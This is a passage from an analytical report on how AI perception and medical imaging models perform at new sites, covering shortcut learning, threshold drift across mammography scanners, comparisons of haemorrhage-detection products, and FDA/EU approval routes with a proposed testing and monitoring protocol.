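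The body does not need the source code or the weights, which manufacturers may not want to hand over. A sealed production computer can receive the recordings and return a list of detected objects with times and positions. The list of training cities is more sensitive because it could reveal where a company plans to launch, so the body would have to keep it confidential. The manufacturer cannot check the labels if the body keeps its recordings secret, so an independent expert should be able to review disputed failures without showing the manufacturer the recordings.

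Replay is less useful for end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, with no list of pedestrians in between. The body could replay matched clips with and without a pedestrian in the road, and check whether the network plans to slow down. The clips would have to be short, because the footage follows the recorded car's path and soon stops matching the network's plan. A linear probe could test whether the network's representation contains the pedestrian's position, but the network might not use that information when it brakes. More of the evidence for these systems would have to come from closed-loop simulation and track tests.

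Approval bodies should not rely on whole-vehicle tests alone, because these can cover only a few places and dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary road trials. Replay can cover thousands of encounters from a dozen cities. It can also show how narrow a success was. A car that needs 21 metres to stop would pass a track test if it detected the dummy at 22 metres, even though a little rain on the lens might have made it fail. However, a poor replay result should not block approval if the manufacturer can show that the whole car handles the same situation safely, since a lidar scanner may detect a pedestrian that the camera misses, or the planner may already have slowed the car.

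## Medical imaging models at new hospitals and on new equipment

At a new hospital, a medical imaging model often still gives most diseased patients higher scores than healthy ones, but its preset threshold may flag far too many patients or far too few. Some models also get worse at telling the two groups apart, because they partly learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

### What changes between hospitals

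*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table shows how the collections differed.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients | The average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH |
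| Disease frequency | 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana |
| Imaging protocol | Mount Sinai took most of its X-rays with portable machines, often because patients were too ill to move, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients |
| Scanner and software | Two Mount Sinai departments used machines from different makers, and one department's images had black and white reversed in storage |
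| Labels | Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which was looser than at the other two |

Mount Sinai's 34.2% reflects both sicker patients and looser labels, and nobody can tell from the labels alone how much each contributed.

### False alarms when a disease is rarer

The share of a model's alarms that are right depends on disease frequency as well as on sensitivity and specificity:

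(sensitivity × frequency) / (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency))

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and examines 10,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 33% | 85% |

To keep the share of false alarms at a third in the second hospital, the model would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

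This effect appeared within a single Melbourne trauma centre. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) tested Aidoc software that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The software's specificity was 97% for both emergency patients and inpatients, but 64.8% of its alarms were correct for emergency patients, compared with 93.4% for inpatients. Of the emergency patients, 6.3% had a bleed, compared with 30.3% of the inpatients. If bleeds had been as common among emergency patients as among inpatients, about 92% of the emergency alarms would have been correct, so the difference in frequency accounts for nearly all of the gap.

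How often a finding appears also depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) reports bleeding in 20.1% of emergency scans for suspected haemorrhage and 8.9% of those for a suspected blocked artery.

Test sets with an unusually high share of diseased patients make a product look more precise than it will be in use. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (2023) describes a haemorrhage model whose alarms were right 70% of the time on a test set where 42% of patients had a bleed. Adjusting for a lower frequency of bleeds, which works out at about 10%, reduced that figure to 27%.

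### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. On new patients from those two hospitals combined, its area under the ROC curve was 0.931. On patients from Indiana, which had supplied no training data, it was 0.815.

The 0.931 overstated the network's performance even at the two training hospitals, where it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's. A network can raise its score on the mixed test by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, because roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and roughly 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one would have an area under the curve of about (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86, without using any information from the lungs.

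A second network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. The metal tokens described earlier helped, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

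The strongest evidence that networks used this information comes from an experiment that changed only how pneumonia was distributed between the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, while keeping its overall frequency at 5%. When both hospitals had 5%, the network scored 0.739 on their patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the network scored 0.899 on their patients and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise at the training hospitals is well established, but the score in Indiana did not improve. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the fall there could be due to chance.

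Adding hospitals to the training data can therefore inflate a developer's score, but it may still produce a better model. The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one hospital each, although these estimates are also imprecise.

A hospital that trains a model only for its own use can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two locations used machines from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the maker as a clue to the disease.

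### COVID-19 detectors and their shortcuts

Developers of early COVID-19 detectors often took X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this close to the worst case, because anything that distinguishes the sources also predicts the label perfectly. They rebuilt such a detector from 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 NIH images without COVID-19. The detector did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

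To find out what the detector used, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small left and right markers between images of infected and uninfected patients. The detector's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 rose when the marker came from an infected patient and fell when it came from an uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the estimate less. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the estimate. Performance at the new hospitals did not improve with simpler networks, or when the positive cases were restricted to those where a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

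Collecting images with and without COVID-19 in the same region did not help either. A detector trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from the same dataset but poorly on images from elsewhere. The Spanish images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital in earlier years, and those with COVID-19 came from many hospitals, so the detector could still infer the label from the source.

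Some shortcuts also work at another hospital. In both collections, infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in some of the same ways, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Part of the score that remained in Spain may therefore have come from features other than the lungs. An external test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new data, a limitation that Salaudeen and colleagues also found in general benchmarks.

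Better data collection can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The study checked only for those shortcuts, so the three datasets could contain others.

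A model's performance can fall even within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested one COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods. The area under the curve was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at another

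A model may miss disease equally often in men and women at one hospital but not at the next. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness as the difference in how often a model missed disease in two groups.

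Models with a higher area under the curve in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere. Fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the correlation was positive but weak. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

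Moving a model to a new hospital can harm one group of patients more than another. For example, when a model that identifies healthy X-rays was moved from Stanford's data to Boston's, the share of ill patients it called healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men. The gap between the two groups grew from almost zero to about 3 points. The overall score would show only a modest decline, much as the average over a whole X-ray collection hid the reversal that OODSelect found.

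Developers can train a model to ignore age, sex or race. Yang and colleagues found that such methods closed most gaps between groups in the original data with little loss of overall accuracy, though often with worse calibration. Across 42 tests, choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the patient's group, as measured with a linear probe, gave smaller gaps on data from elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data.

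Yang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each dataset, so an outdated threshold is unlikely to explain these gaps. A hospital that resets a model's threshold for its patients as a whole should still check the model's performance in each important group.

### What the reviews found

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found that models with strong results on their developers' data lost some of their specificity at other sites, 24% of it in the worst case, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. This could happen if many models gave higher scores at new sites and kept their old thresholds, but a real loss of ability could also lower specificity. Training on data from several centres improved transfer, as did adding synthetic training images, which in one case raised the area under the curve at an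 outside site from 0.836 to 0.933.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) combined 51 studies of brain haemorrhage detection and found an average sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 95.3%. Results were nearly the same on private hospital data as on public datasets, but the two groups of studies tested different algorithms, so the similarity does not show whether a given algorithm stays accurate on data from a new hospital.

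Results also vary widely around the averages. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) covers 32 studies of 13 haemorrhage products, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7%. As the prediction intervals discussed earlier also show, a hospital can learn little about its own result from an average, even a precise one.

Some of the variation comes from differences between patients. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) reports that the pooled sensitivity of commercial products was 94.8% for bleeding within the brain tissue but 83.6% for bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain. A hospital with a higher proportion of the second kind would measure a lower overall sensitivity, even if the software detected each kind as well there as at other hospitals.

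### Mammography software and the moving threshold

The clearest threshold failure occurred in north-east Scotland. Mia, a commercial program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, analysed mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019, after radiologists had read them. Its area under the curve was 0.95, but at the manufacturer's threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% recalled by the screening service.

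A new threshold for the site lowered Mia's recall rate, but the rate rose again as four of the mammography machines received a software update. Mia had not changed, yet its monthly recall rate went from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The first human reader's recall rate stayed below 8% throughout, so the change in the images did not mislead people in the same way.

Decisions at a fixed threshold can go badly wrong while the area under the curve stays the same. For example, suppose the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an area of 0.95, and the threshold flags 5% of healthy patients. A change in equipment then shifts every score by one standard deviation.

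| Change in every score | Area under the curve | Diseased patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 75% | 5% |
| Up by one standard deviation | 0.95 | 95% | 26% |
| Down by one standard deviation | 0.95 | 37% | 0.4% |

The Scottish results resembled those in the second row. With separate thresholds for images from before and after the update, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 5.4% and 86.1% for the first reader. Mia would also have flagged about a third of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Setting the thresholds took data from more than 16,000 screens, plus 35 extra cancer cases because too few of the original cases dated from after the update. Many clinics would struggle to collect that much data.

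A drop in scores is more dangerous, because the resulting low recall rate may be mistaken for good performance. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The same threshold flagged 23.5% of images from Siemens machines but 5.0% from Philips machines. Cancers found at screening had a median score of 75 on Siemens images and 28 on Philips images. On the Philips machines, the program missed 12 of 35 cancers, including those that appeared within a year of screening.

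Using a separate threshold for each machine raised sensitivity on the Philips images from 65.7% to 77.1% and cut the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. Radiologists had caught 94.3% of the cancers in the Philips images. Blum and colleagues conclude that the program still performed poorly on Philips, and suggest that the training data contained too few images from such machines. It is less certain that the program still did worse on Philips than on the other machines. With separate thresholds, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips and 87.7% for Siemens, but the Philips images included only 35 cancers, too few to confirm a difference. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, so the results are probably a little optimistic.

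Google's mammography system had a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The area under the curve was 0.98, the same as in an earlier test on stored images. But the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10% in the following weeks.

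The Scottish and Google results both involve the same change of equipment. The Scottish machines were all Hologic Selenia Dimensions, while Mia's earlier calibration had included an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. In Google's stored images, the recall rate was 10.9% on the Dimensions and 6.3% on the older model. Both products, which were developed separately, recalled too many women on the newer machine, so a buyer should not assume that approval for one of a manufacturer's machines covers the next.

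A hospital can detect a jump in recalls much sooner than a loss of sensitivity. In London, 3,678 screens were enough to measure a recall rate of 12% to within about 1 percentage point. The whole trial found only 73 cancers, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% would have been uncertain by about 7 points either way. Resetting the threshold until the recall rate looks normal is therefore only a partial fix, because the hospital may not know how many cancers the new threshold misses.

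### Brain haemorrhage products on the same scans

Comparing products on the same patients removes differences in disease frequency and labelling. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three products on 3,902 head CT scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, of which 176 showed a bleed. All three were already in clinical use elsewhere and had European and American clearance. Two of the manufacturers asked to stay anonymous.

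| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Product A | 61.4% | 97.2% |
| Product B | 63.6% | 97.5% |
| Aidoc | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| First radiologist, usually a trainee | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| Second radiologist | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Products A and B were worse than Aidoc at separating patients with a bleed from the rest. Both missed more bleeds and raised more false alarms, so a new threshold could not bring either up to Aidoc's level. Lowering the threshold would catch more bleeds but add still more false alarms. The study cannot show whether A and B had been better at their developers' own test sites.

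All the sensitivities may be slightly too high, because the researchers treated a scan as negative if both radiologists and all three products had called it negative. Aidoc found 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist missed. Combining Aidoc's results with that radiologist's would have raised sensitivity to 96.0%, on the generous assumption that the radiologist would accept every correct alert from Aidoc and dismiss every false one.

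Aidoc's results varied moderately between hospitals. In Melbourne, its sensitivity was 85.7% and its specificity 96.8%. Patient selection probably explains part of the difference. Järlevi and colleagues excluded people with tumours or a head scan in the previous two months, while in Melbourne, tumours and thickened membranes after surgery caused some of the false alarms. *Deep learning in neurosurgery* describes an American study of 3,605 scans in which Aidoc was also less accurate than expected, particularly in patients who had already had brain surgery.

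The age of a bleed can also affect whether a product detects it. Aidoc found only 7 of 13 bleeds among Melbourne's outpatients, and 4 of the 6 it missed were no longer fresh. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable detection rate. But older bleeds can look less bright on CT, so a product that works in an emergency department may do worse in a clinic where patients come weeks after an injury.

### Where models transferred well

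In an earlier test, Google's system also found more cancers than the first human reader. The test used stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services, taken on machines from three manufacturers. The system flagged 54.1% of cancers, including those found up to 39 months later, compared with 43.7% for the reader. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). These mammograms dated from 2015 and 2016, close in time to the data that the team used to set the initial threshold for London. The system therefore transferred well between sites in the same period, but it needed a new threshold for the London images, which came from 2023.

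Sharma and Ng (2023), a study in which Kheiron was involved, also concluded that this kind of software has potential across different screening programmes, equipment and countries. That conclusion is compatible with the Scottish failure if each site sets its own threshold. Blum and colleagues cite the study as further evidence that device-specific thresholds help.

Aidoc's results were fairly consistent for fresh bleeds, perhaps partly because CT scanners measure density on a standard physical scale, whereas mammography manufacturers process images in their own ways. Training data and design must matter too, because the other two products in Stockholm analysed the same CT scans and missed more than a third of the bleeds.

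In the pneumonia experiment, the network that performed as well in Indiana as at its two training hospitals had been trained with the same disease frequency at both, so recognising which hospital an image came from would have helped it little in predicting pneumonia. It scored 0.739 at the training hospitals, the lowest of the networks, so a developer choosing by that score would have rejected it.

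Good accuracy at a new hospital does not guarantee a benefit there. The Melbourne radiologists were already fast and rarely missed a bleed. An audit of 2,916 scans found two small bleeds that nobody had reported or followed up. After the hospital installed Aidoc, the average time to report a scan with a bleed rose from 67 to 80 minutes. The software may not have caused the delay, since nine of the 26 radiologists who answered a survey never used it.

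## How medical device regulators could test transfer

In the US, the EU and the UK, a manufacturer can sell imaging software without showing that it works at a set number of hospitals or on a set range of scanners. Regulators ask for evidence from outside the development sites, but much of what they receive stays confidential. A stronger check would combine an independent test on images from hospitals unknown to the manufacturer with a short trial run at each hospital that buys the software.

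### Routes to market

A device's route to the US market depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, describe 510(k) clearance as the most common and fastest route. The manufacturer shows, often without a clinical trial, that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo classification, and later products can then use them as their comparison (*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). High-risk devices need premarket approval.

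In the EU, diagnostic software usually needs a certificate from a notified body, which reviews the manufacturer's clinical evidence. Great Britain has its own mark but also accepts the EU's CE mark, so software can reach British hospitals without being tested on British images.

| Route | Evidence from other sites | Monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) | Draft guidance recommends test data from new sites | The FDA generally does not require a plan in the application |
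| US De Novo | As for 510(k) | The FDA may require a plan for that type of device |
| US premarket approval | As for 510(k), with stronger clinical evidence | A plan may be a condition of approval |
| EU | Enough clinical evidence for the intended use, with no set number of sites | The manufacturer must have a plan and keep its clinical evaluation up to date |
| Great Britain | Similar to the EU | The manufacturer must have a plan |

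The EU's AI Act will add a more explicit rule about transfer. A system's training and test data must reflect the geographical and practical setting where people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. This rule was due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has delayed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Until then, notified bodies have to rely on the general requirement for clinical evidence.

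### Are three hospitals enough?

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives more detail on what such evidence should look like. The agency issued it as a draft in January 2025 and has not yet finalised it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Its recommendations will not be binding even once it is final.

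In the draft, the FDA says that test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and that manufacturers should keep that data away from the developers. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate".

Success at three sites provides little evidence about the rest of the country. If software worked at only 37% of hospitals, it would still work at all three hospitals in a random sample about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Success at all three is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with failure at more than 60% of hospitals. To show that it works at 90% or more, the software would have to succeed at 29 out of 29 hospitals, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. These calculations assume random selection, but manufacturers normally choose their own test sites.

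The FDA also recommends reporting results separately by site and equipment, as well as by sex, age, race and ethnicity. It warns that a model may learn shortcuts when different groups of patients come from different sites. But a group only has to be large enough for a firm conclusion if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft and still report a result as imprecise as the Swiss one for Philips mammography machines, which was based on 35 cancers.

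For software that assists a doctor, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without the software. A reader study can show whether doctors ignore good advice or accept bad advice, but it is expensive, which limits how many hospitals and scanners it can cover.

### Updates and changes after approval

A manufacturer can agree some future updates with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). As Sandalow and colleagues explain, a plan must describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The updates must stay within the device's intended use. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new application (Brown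 and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Such a plan could help with transfer. For example, a manufacturer could specify how it will reset the threshold for each new scanner model, how many local images it will use and what result the new threshold must achieve. But these plans cover changes to the device itself. In Scotland, an update to the mammography machines caused the problem, and someone would have had to notice it before any plan could help.

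The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that many AI devices undergo mainly retrospective tests, on data collected earlier, and that these tests are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency asked hospitals and manufacturers how they measure performance in use, what prompts them to investigate, and how they respond when performance falls. The request proposed no new policy, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

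A newer FDA discussion paper covers generative AI devices, which can produce varied outputs such as free text. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a two-stage test, with benchmarks first and then confirmation under realistic clinical conditions. One option for the second stage is shadow deployment, where software analyses current patients' data without affecting their care, as in the London test of Google's mammography system. The same approach would suit ordinary imaging software.

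### What public records show

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined the FDA's public documents for 903 devices and found that 505 of them (56%) had a clinical performance study on record at the time of clearance. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that almost a quarter of the applications stated that there had been no such study, and nearly a fifth did not specify whether there had been one. Among the 505, 38% of the studies were retrospective, 29% gave information by sex, and 23% gave it by age. Manufacturers later recalled 43 of the 903 devices.

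Diab and Lotter (2025) argue that sparse public summaries do not prove that testing was limited. The study acknowledges that the FDA may have received more information than it published. Some evidence suggests that the agency looks beyond the summaries. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, over several years, the FDA put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one radiology product code, each time partly because of problems with performance testing.

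The 903 devices also include many kinds of software, and a program that measures an image may not need the same study as one that detects cancer. So the 56% figure is a poor estimate of how many products have had adequate tests. It is better evidence that buyers lack information, since a hospital with Philips scanners cannot use a confidential result to decide whether a product will work with them. The FDA could provide much of the missing information by publishing, for each product, the number of patients and the results for every test site and scanner model.

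Evidence that patients benefit is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) searched for published studies and for trial registrations linked from the FDA's summaries, and found patient outcome tests for only three devices. It could have missed trials that neither source listed.

### What the Swedish mammography trial leaves open

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports one of the strongest trials of imaging software. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to conventional screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

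Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for conventional screening, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group (82 against 93). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction, but it showed that the rate was unlikely to be more than 20% higher, the margin set in advance.

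Random assignment makes this good evidence that the software caused the improvement in that screening service. But all the women were in one country, and the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. For predicting how the software would perform at a hospital elsewhere, the 106,000 women are in some ways a single observation, because they all came from one service.

If a different machine lowered all of the trial's risk scores, as appeared to happen with another product on Philips images, some cancers would move into the group that only one radiologist reads. The benefits also depend on how a country organises screening. In interim results, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, mostly because fewer mammograms needed a second reader. American clinics generally use one reader already, so they could not expect the same saving.

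Another country might not need to repeat the whole Swedish trial. It could run the software on stored mammograms from its own machines and check whether known cancers still receive high scores and whether the share of mammograms rated high-risk is similar to Sweden's. If so, the Swedish results are much more relevant, although local radiologists may still respond to the software differently.

### A proposed protocol for regulators

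The following protocol is a proposal for breast-screening software, with numbers that a regulator would need to adapt for other diseases.

1. The manufacturer freezes the software and its thresholds, names the scanners it wants to cover, and gives the regulator a confidential list of hospitals that supplied development data.
2. An independent laboratory draws 30 other hospitals at random and keeps their names secret.
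3. From each hospital, the laboratory takes every cancer from a fixed period and 300 randomly chosen women without cancer. It adds hospitals with less common scanners until it has at least 170 cancers for each scanner type.
4. It runs the software offline and reports the results by scanner, hospital and patient group. The product must pass on every scanner in the claim.
5. Each hospital that buys the product checks it locally before use, then monitors it under a stop rule.

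Suppose the regulator requires a sensitivity above 80%. If the test set has 170 cancers imaged on one scanner type, the software would need to find at least 145. A product with a true sensitivity of 80% would have slightly less than a 5% chance of passing, while one with 90% would have about a 98% chance. If the claim covers five scanner types, the product with 90% sensitivity would have about a 90% chance of passing all five tests, assuming they are independent.

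The five tests need 850 cancers, or about 28 per hospital if the 30 hospitals are enough to cover every scanner. That is too few to judge any one hospital, but enough to estimate roughly how much hospitals differ and to calculate a prediction interval for a new one. The same images can count towards minimum numbers for age groups or women with dense breast tissue. Requiring 170 cancers for every combination of scanner, age and density would quickly become impractical, so the regulator should choose in advance the few combinations where it most expects poor performance.

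Including every cancer but only a sample of healthy women saves the laboratory a great deal of work. If one woman in 200 has cancer, collecting 850 cancers takes about 170,000 screening visits, but the laboratory has to process fewer than 10,000 sets of images. It can estimate the detection rate from the cancers and the false-alarm rate from the healthy sample, then combine the two using the real frequency of cancer.

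A hidden test also cannot cover the newest scanners and scanner updates, because the laboratory must use images that are at least two or three years old to include cancers that appear between screening rounds. The local check is therefore essential.

### The local check and the stop rule

In the local check, the hospital would run the software on 2,000 consecutive patients without showing the results to doctors. If the software flags 5% of them, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point. A failure as large as the Scottish one would be obvious much sooner, because the software would flag about 48 of the first 100 women instead of about five.

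Those 2,000 patients would include only about ten cancers, so the hospital should also test the software on around 60 stored cancers from its current scanners. If it finds 54, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. That estimate is imprecise, but the test should reveal a drop as severe as the one on the Swiss Philips machines, where the software found 66% of cancers. Blended-scan analysis or patient-level similarity scores might help the hospital choose which cases to examine more closely, but neither can replace testing on labelled cancers.

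A stop rule says in advance when the hospital must switch the software off. Suppose the software normally flags 10% of about 400 patients a week. The hospital could keep a running total, in percentage points:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's flagged percentage − 12)

It stops using the software if the total exceeds 6. In a normal week the total stays at or near zero. If a scanner update raises the flagged share to 25%, the total reaches 13 in the first week. If the share rises only to 14%, the total grows by 2 a week and passes 6 in the fourth week. A second total, which adds 8 minus the flagged percentage each week, would detect a fall in the flagged share. If the share fell to 5%, this total would pass 6 in the third week.

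These totals cannot reveal a loss of sensitivity that leaves the flagged share unchanged. With 400 patients a week, the hospital sees about two cancers, so it would need about a year to collect 100 cases. Fifty similar hospitals could collect 100 in a week, so a national body should pool their results by scanner model and software version. Hospitals should also have doctors read some unflagged scans without seeing the software's result. Otherwise, a cancer missed by both the software and a doctor relying on it may go undiscovered for years.

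When a hospital reaches a limit, its doctors should go back to reading scans without the software until someone has found the cause and repeated the local check. The hospital should also repeat the check after a scanner upgrade, even if the totals have not changed. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has proposed a broadly similar scheme, with quality programmes at each hospital before, during and after deployment, and eventually accreditation.

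### Cost, privacy and small manufacturers

The hidden test would be expensive for one product but much cheaper per product if many shared it. Most of the labels already exist in biopsy and follow-up records, but the laboratory would need to replace some images every year to keep the test secret. An independent laboratory may suit the work better than the FDA, which Sandalow and colleagues say lost nearly 15% of its staff between 2023 and September 2025. Members of an FDA advisory committee have already discussed having independent bodies test generative AI devices.

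To protect privacy, the laboratory could send sealed software to the hospitals and collect only the counts of correct and incorrect results, so patients' images would never leave each hospital. However, the laboratory could not easily inspect disputed labels, and each hospital would need suitable computers and staff. Results for very small groups would still need protection, because a count of one could identify a patient.

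A small company may find it hard to persuade 30 hospitals to share images, so a common test could help it compete with larger companies. It could also start with a claim for one scanner type and add others later. Small hospitals would have more difficulty, because a clinic that screens 5,000 women a year finds about 25 cancers and would need more than two years to collect 60. Clinics with the same scanner model and settings could share a set of stored cancers, but each would still check the proportion of cases flagged at its own site.

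### The petition for a lighter US route

In October 2025, the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let experienced manufacturers skip some of these premarket reviews. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a manufacturer with one 510(k) clearance could have launched related types of product without a new application. In return, it would have had to monitor those products after sale, publish information about them and train users. Harrison.ai argued that American patients were missing out on tools already available elsewhere.

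The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, the agency argued that a clearance for one product does not show that a manufacturer will develop or test the next one properly. The data, reference diagnoses and clinical knowledge needed for one disease may not suit another. The FDA also disputed the claim that radiologists would readily notice a fault. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often cannot tell whether an alert is correct without a biopsy.

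This decision was reasonable, because even products with American clearance can perform badly at a new hospital, as two of the three haemorrhage products did in Stockholm. The petition also relied on monitoring after sale, which is slow to reveal missed disease, and Carey reports that it gave the FDA no way to evaluate each manufacturer's plan.

Harrison.ai's reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), makes some better arguments. The company wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies, and to give more weight to data from other countries. A hidden test of the software alone would cover far more hospitals than a reader study can, but it would not show how doctors use the results, so some products would still need a smaller reader study. Foreign data are also useful when the scanners and patients are similar to those in the US, but the laboratory should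 report them separately from American results.

The company also complains that manufacturers remove findings from their products or narrow the products' use to satisfy the FDA, and that nobody systematically counts how often this happens. Such a count would be worth having, but it would need to record the reasons. Removing a useful finding because a study costs too much may harm patients, while excluding a scanner on which the software misses a third of cancers protects them.
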